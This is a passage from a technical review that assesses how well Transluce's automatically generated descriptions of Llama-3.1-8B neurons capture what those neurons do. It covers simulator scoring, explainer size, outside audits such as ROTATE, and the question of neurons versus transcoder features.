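Choi and colleagues found the same dip with the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, the fine-tuned version and the Llama explainer on the same 2,000 neurons, so a quirk of one explainer is unlikely to be the cause. The neurons around layer 11 may be harder to describe, or their strongest activations may depend on something that isn't obvious from the excerpts. But the same simulator scored all three sets of descriptions, so the dip could also occur because the simulator is worse at predicting what these neurons do.

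A layer's average score can also hide large differences between its neurons. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores have two peaks, with one group of neurons scoring well and another poorly. Anyone who uses the descriptions should therefore check each neuron's score rather than rely on the layer's average.

### What the simulator may have learned

Transluce did most of its scoring on the validation set, which it had also used to choose the best descriptions. Some descriptions win partly because they happen to fit the validation excerpts unusually well. To measure this effect, Choi and colleagues also scored the winners for 100 random neurons on the test set, where their scores were 0.04 lower on average. This drop is too small to explain the gap with OpenAI, and it does not affect the human comparison, which used the test set. However, a lucky fit is more likely when there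 are more candidates, so some of the measured benefit of sampling 25 descriptions is probably due to luck.

In the test, the validation and test scores of individual neurons were highly correlated. This is reassuring, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of individual autoencoder features could change greatly when they drew a different sample of activating excerpts. In one of their models, differences between samples accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in simulation scores.

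It is harder to find out what the simulator learned during fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues suggest asking people to predict activations from descriptions and training the simulator on those predictions, so that it doesn't rely on links that make no sense to people.

A trained simulator can also learn to predict activations without using the description. Chen showed this by training a small network on stored excerpts for 360 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small. On 100 other features, the network scored 0.526 with descriptions. The same network trained without them scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much. The network could take a shortcut by predicting a peak at the middle token, since about nine in ten of the activating excerpts peak there. When Chen tested the network on text cut at random points, even the version with descriptions scored only 0.193.

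Transluce's excerpts should not have this flaw, because the web excerpts start at random points and the chats start at the beginning. The simulator could still have learned other regularities, such as which kinds of words tend to activate neurons in general. That would raise the scores of good and bad descriptions alike, so the average of 0.61 could be too high without much change in the ranking of two descriptions of the same neuron. A preference for certain wording is more serious for the comparison with the human expert, because it could change which description scores higher.

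One way to check whether a simulator uses the descriptions is to give it ones that belong to other neurons or features. Chen did this with a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on autoencoder features, and its average score fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so nearly all of the score came from the descriptions. Choi and colleagues do not report such a test for their fine-tuned simulator, but some indirect evidence suggests that it uses them too. The five candidate descriptions for L31/N8883, the neuron that activates on "ab", had scores from 0.01 to 0.86. If the simulator had ignored the descriptions, all five would have scored the same.

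### Does the explainer have to be large?

Transluce's Llama explainer is one piece of evidence that good descriptions don't require the largest models. OpenAI had found that more capable explainers did better, which suggested the opposite. Li and colleagues, from Transluce and MIT, tested the question further with explainers that work differently.

Li and colleagues' explainers take a feature itself as input instead of reading excerpts. Each autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a vector, or list, of 4,096 numbers. Li and colleagues insert the feature's vector into the explainer's input as if it were a word and ask what it means. They trained the explainers to answer with the feature's description from Neuronpedia, then tested them on 1,550 features left out of the training and on complete internal states from ordinary web text,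 which combine many features.

Llama-3.1-8B can take its own vectors directly, but Llama-3.1-70B uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the 8B model's vectors into the kind it uses. Li and colleagues tried starting this matrix with random values and training it along with the explainer. They also tried first training it to turn the 8B model's internal states into those of the 70B model on the same text.

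| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Score on new features | Score on complete states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, small added weights trained | 0.456 | 0.506 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 0.452 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.337 | 0.389 |

The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but this did not make up for working with another model's vectors. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model only through small added weights, so the second row is the fairest comparison. With the pre-trained projection, the 70B model matched the 8B model on new features but fell far behind on complete states, where it did worse than copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data. Without the pre-trained projection,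 it was worse on both.

The 8B model's advantage depends more on having similar internal states to the model it explains than on being the same model. Llama-3-8B, the previous version, has nearly the same states as Llama-3.1-8B and explained it about as well, with scores of 0.446 and 0.493. Qwen3-8B is the same size but has very different internal states, and it scored 0.406 and 0.211. Similarity also reduced the training data needed. With 1,024 features per layer, under 1 per cent of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 80 per cent of its final simulation score on new features, while Qwen3-8B reached 24 per cent.

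The explainer model's general skill still matters. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the chat version explained the base model better than the base model explained itself. A language model scored the explanations from 0 to 1 by comparing them with Neuronpedia's descriptions. The chat version averaged 0.57 and the base model 0.43.

These results may not extend to MLP neurons. Li and colleagues worked with features of the internal state that passes from layer to layer, and in early experiments their explainers did poorly on features from other parts of the model. Transluce's explainer also takes only text as input, so it doesn't benefit directly from having started as the same model as its subject. The main evidence that a small explainer is enough for Transluce's method is still the Llama explainer's narrow lead over the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini,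 as measured by Transluce's own simulator.

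## Do the descriptions capture what the neurons do?

Tests by other researchers suggest that Transluce's descriptions usually identify the text that activates a neuron most strongly. The descriptions cover weaker activations less well and give limited information about how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Why a high score can mislead

The clearest warning comes from a test of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them in a sentence. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation.

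On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the text that fit its explanation (precision 0.64), and 50 per cent of the text that activated it fit the explanation (recall 0.50). One explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", but in the test sentences the neuron activated on 1959 and not on 2003. Explanations with higher simulation scores did no better in this test (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find.

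The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. If a neuron responds strongly to years and very weakly to half of all other words, even a good description would have poor recall. *FADE* (2025), a later framework for evaluating descriptions, avoids this problem by measuring precision across many thresholds instead of one.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues use an invented case to show how a high score and a poor explanation can go together. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". In OpenAI's top-and-random scoring, all five top excerpts contain "2000". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up somewhere in the test. If a fraction n of the excerpts in the corpus contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

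1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the explanation would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

The audit did not cover Transluce's descriptions, so we can only infer whether they have the same weakness. Like OpenAI, Transluce scores each description on just five random sequences, so those sequences are no more likely to reveal the mistake. If they do reveal it, the score drops less. Suppose that each top sequence has one activating token, all equally strong, and the simulator wrongly predicts one more activation at "2001". The score would fall to about 0.91 with OpenAI's five top excerpts, but only to about 0.98 with Transluce's 20. Having more top sequences does make the mistake more likely to show up, because passages that mention 2000 may well mention 2001 too. But when "2001" is absent from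 the test, the exact description and the overly broad one would score the same, so choosing the highest-scoring of 25 candidates would not favor the exact one.

### Outside tests of Transluce's descriptions

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested the descriptions of 2,560 neurons, 80 from each of Llama's 32 layers. Given each description, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the neuron's peak activation was higher, on average, for the first five.

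Transluce's descriptions passed for 89.8 per cent of the neurons. The researchers had the ordinary GPT-4o-mini write descriptions from the same exemplars, without Transluce's fine-tuning or its selection among candidates, and these passed for 85.6 per cent. This is useful evidence that Transluce's extra steps improve the descriptions, because the test didn't use Transluce's simulator. The improvement is modest, though, and the test is easy to pass. The description "Year 2000 and 2001" would probably pass, because the sentences about 2000 would raise the average well above the average for unrelated sentences.

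A harder comparison followed in April 2026, from a team that included two of the same researchers. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced ROTATE, a method that starts from a neuron's weights rather than from text. We can multiply a list of weights w by the matrix that Llama uses to turn its final internal state into next-token predictions. The result, z, has one number for every token in the vocabulary. For a polysemantic neuron these numbers may show no clear pattern, so ROTATE searches for a nearby vector v that gives high values to only a few tokens. It does this by maximizing

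λ × log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + cos(v, w)

where z is now calculated from v. Kurtosis is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in z. It is 0 for a bell curve and very large when a few values stand far apart from the rest. If one token in 1,000 had the value 1 and the others 0, for example, it would be about 995. The cosine term keeps v close to the neuron's real weights, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

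After each search, ROTATE masks the tokens it has found and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results "vocabulary channels". One neuron in Llama's layer 18 has channels for instructions, acceptance, loyalty and control, which together suggest something like obedience.

To describe a neuron, a language model first describes 25 channels from each of its two sets of input weights, w₁ and w₂, using each channel's top tokens and some text examples. It then combines these into a description of at most 50 words for each polarity. The method uses text to describe the channels, but not to find them. Describing 50 channels for every neuron in Llama would take about 23 million calls to a language model, as many as Transluce used to write its candidate descriptions.

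Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with Transluce's on 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22. Gemini 3 Flash saw a text that activates the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the result counted as a tie unless both judgements agreed. The texts came from three sources:

- the 100 strongest activations in a sample of the Pile, a large public text collection
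- the activations ranked 100 to 500 in the same sample
- the 100 strongest activations in Transluce's own FineWeb test set

ROTATE did best against Transluce on ranks 100 to 500, winning 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer. Its margins were smaller on the strongest Pile activations and on FineWeb, but across these tests it beat both Transluce and a second rival method in nearly every setting. The wider margin on ranks 100 to 500 makes sense because Transluce's explainer sees only excerpts from the extreme end of a neuron's range. The Pile tests may also favour ROTATE, which used Pile examples for its descriptions. The FineWeb result is therefore stronger evidence for ROTATE, since Transluce had drawn on that collection.

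However, the judge's instructions favour descriptions that cover many things. A description should win if any one of its themes fits the text, and the judge should not penalize it for the others. Two of the published examples show how this works:

| Activating text | ROTATE's description, abridged | Transluce's description | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cruise review mentioning "the Posh Dining Room" | The word "the", with workplaces, code, strength, logins, places and perhaps female names | "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation" | ROTATE |
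| A passage about the English prose poem | Code, technical documents, word fragments, Slavic languages and coupons | "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation" | Transluce |

In the first example, ROTATE's description won although most of its themes are unrelated to the text. Using it to predict when the neuron is active might produce many false alarms, which this test would not detect. In the 2023 audit's terms, the test is closer to measuring recall than precision. Avrahamy and colleagues checked the judge against three graduate students on 50 comparisons, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the students followed the same instructions as the judge, so the check does not address this problem.

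ROTATE is also limited to what shows up in the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it misses neurons that track a word's position or regulate the model's confidence. They chose layers 18 and 22 because the model's internal state there lines up well with the vocabulary. In a separate test of whether single channels predict activations, ROTATE scored 71 per cent in layer 18 but about 50 per cent in layers 4 and 8. The result is good evidence that Transluce's descriptions miss some of what activates a neuron, but it does not show that ROTATE's would be better labels for the whole model.

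### What happens when the neurons change

Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's explanations matched the neurons' effects, by swapping activations between prompts. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should change the model's answer to 2001. They swapped activations in groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capitals.

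Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, though explanations about numbers worked somewhat better. Neurons that the researchers chose by measuring which ones responded to the concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the best fifth of them produced 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. The explanations had therefore failed to identify the relevant neurons. The researchers found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer.

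Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a related test on Transluce's descriptions. They held a neuron's activation at a high value while Llama wrote text, did the same with two other neurons, and asked GPT-4o-mini which text matched the first neuron's description. Transluce's descriptions did worse on this test than descriptions based on the tokens a neuron makes more likely, though they had done better at predicting what activates a neuron. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on this test. In one example, a feature activates on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest that its role is to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

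Transluce's own evidence that the descriptions can help find neurons that affect Llama's answers comes from Monitor, the interface it built on them. Llama often gets it wrong when asked which of two numbers, such as 9.8 and 9.11, is larger, and Monitor showed that neurons with descriptions about Bible verses were active on this question. Transluce then silenced the 500 neurons whose descriptions best matched "bible verses", about one in every 900 in the model. Accuracy on such comparisons rose from 55 to 76 per cent, while silencing random neurons gave 54 to 57 per cent.

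GPT-4's explanations had mostly failed in this kind of comparison. One possible reason for the improvement is that the model reads the numbers as Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Transluce's researchers also considered other explanations. For example, the same neurons might respond to dates or software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. The researchers also warned that the result might be overfitted. If someone tries several concepts or group sizes and keeps the one that works, the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

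Random neurons are also a weak control. Most of them are probably inactive on a question about two decimals, so silencing them changes little. A stricter control would be to silence 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have unrelated descriptions. If accuracy stayed near 55 per cent, we could be more confident that the descriptions point to the right neurons.

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, then used Transluce's descriptions to pick out 23 by hand and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they multiplied a group's activations by a constant, the model's top answer changed in a way that fit the group's label, for every group except "state". For instance,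 when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079-, could make the model answer most of them with the state instead of the capital.

These results show that the descriptions can help researchers find neurons that matter, at least when a separate method has already narrowed the search. But the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons partly for their meaningful descriptions, so the results don't establish that a typical description describes its neuron's role correctly. Even among those 23, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that leads to "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say their approach still needs better automatic descriptions.

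Other researchers have used the descriptions without testing the neurons in this way. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* covers 54 prompts about moral questions and counts a neuron as ethics-related if its description contains certain terms. About 5 per cent of the neurons that Transluce's tool displayed qualified. They tended to rank higher on trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five, than on the other prompts. The researchers did not check individual descriptions on these prompts. If the descriptions miss some of what activates a neuron, the 5 per cent could be too low or too high, and the differences in rank could partly reflect which neurons have ethical words in their descriptions.

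### Are neurons the right thing to describe?

All of these tests evaluate descriptions of individual neurons. Many interpretability researchers would object that a polysemantic neuron has no single meaning, so even the best possible description of it would be either vague or incomplete. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work, including methods that give each neuron only one description. It proposes breaking an explanation into separate parts, grouping them by meaning, and refining each group against the neuron's activations.

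The more common response is to replace neurons with learned features. Arora and colleagues give several reasons for staying with neurons. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, which leaves part of the computation in an error term that nobody can interpret. Its features can also be polysemantic, and using them to follow a model through training takes extra computation. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids both the approximation error and the extra computation.

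Many researchers nevertheless believed that explaining a behaviour took far more neurons than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute that belief partly to earlier comparisons, which used the output of the MLP layer, where all of its neurons are mixed together, instead of the neurons' activations. Switching to activations cut the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features on their grammar task. But a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour even if some of those neurons have more than one meaning.

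Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), both affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, tested that second point more directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared neurons in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B with features from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of rarely active features. They used a sorting test that measures how easily a judge can tell the text that activates one unit from the text that activates others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the text was drawn from the whole range of activations.

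This fits the results for Transluce's descriptions, which also do best on the strongest activations. It suggests that part of the problem lies in the neurons. Adding weaker exemplars to the explainer's prompt would cover more of a neuron's behaviour, but the explainer would then have to fit more unrelated things into one phrase.

Transcoders have weaknesses too. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. The other features were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which raises doubts about whether the model uses them.

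But the transcoders captured some concepts that single neurons did not. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature's top activation fell on the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron's almost never did. Gemma also had no neuron specifically for the colour red. It used three polysemantic neurons, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented red more cleanly. A list of single-neuron descriptions would have no entry for such a concept, however good the explainer.

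The comparison is of limited use for judging Transluce's work because it uses a different model, covers transcoders rather than autoencoders, and relies on automated measures of interpretability without a systematic human evaluation. Shabalin and Piotrowski do recommend treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which supports Transluce's choice to do so. They also found that a neuron's weaker activations form several coherent groups, so a neuron might need more than one description for each polarity.
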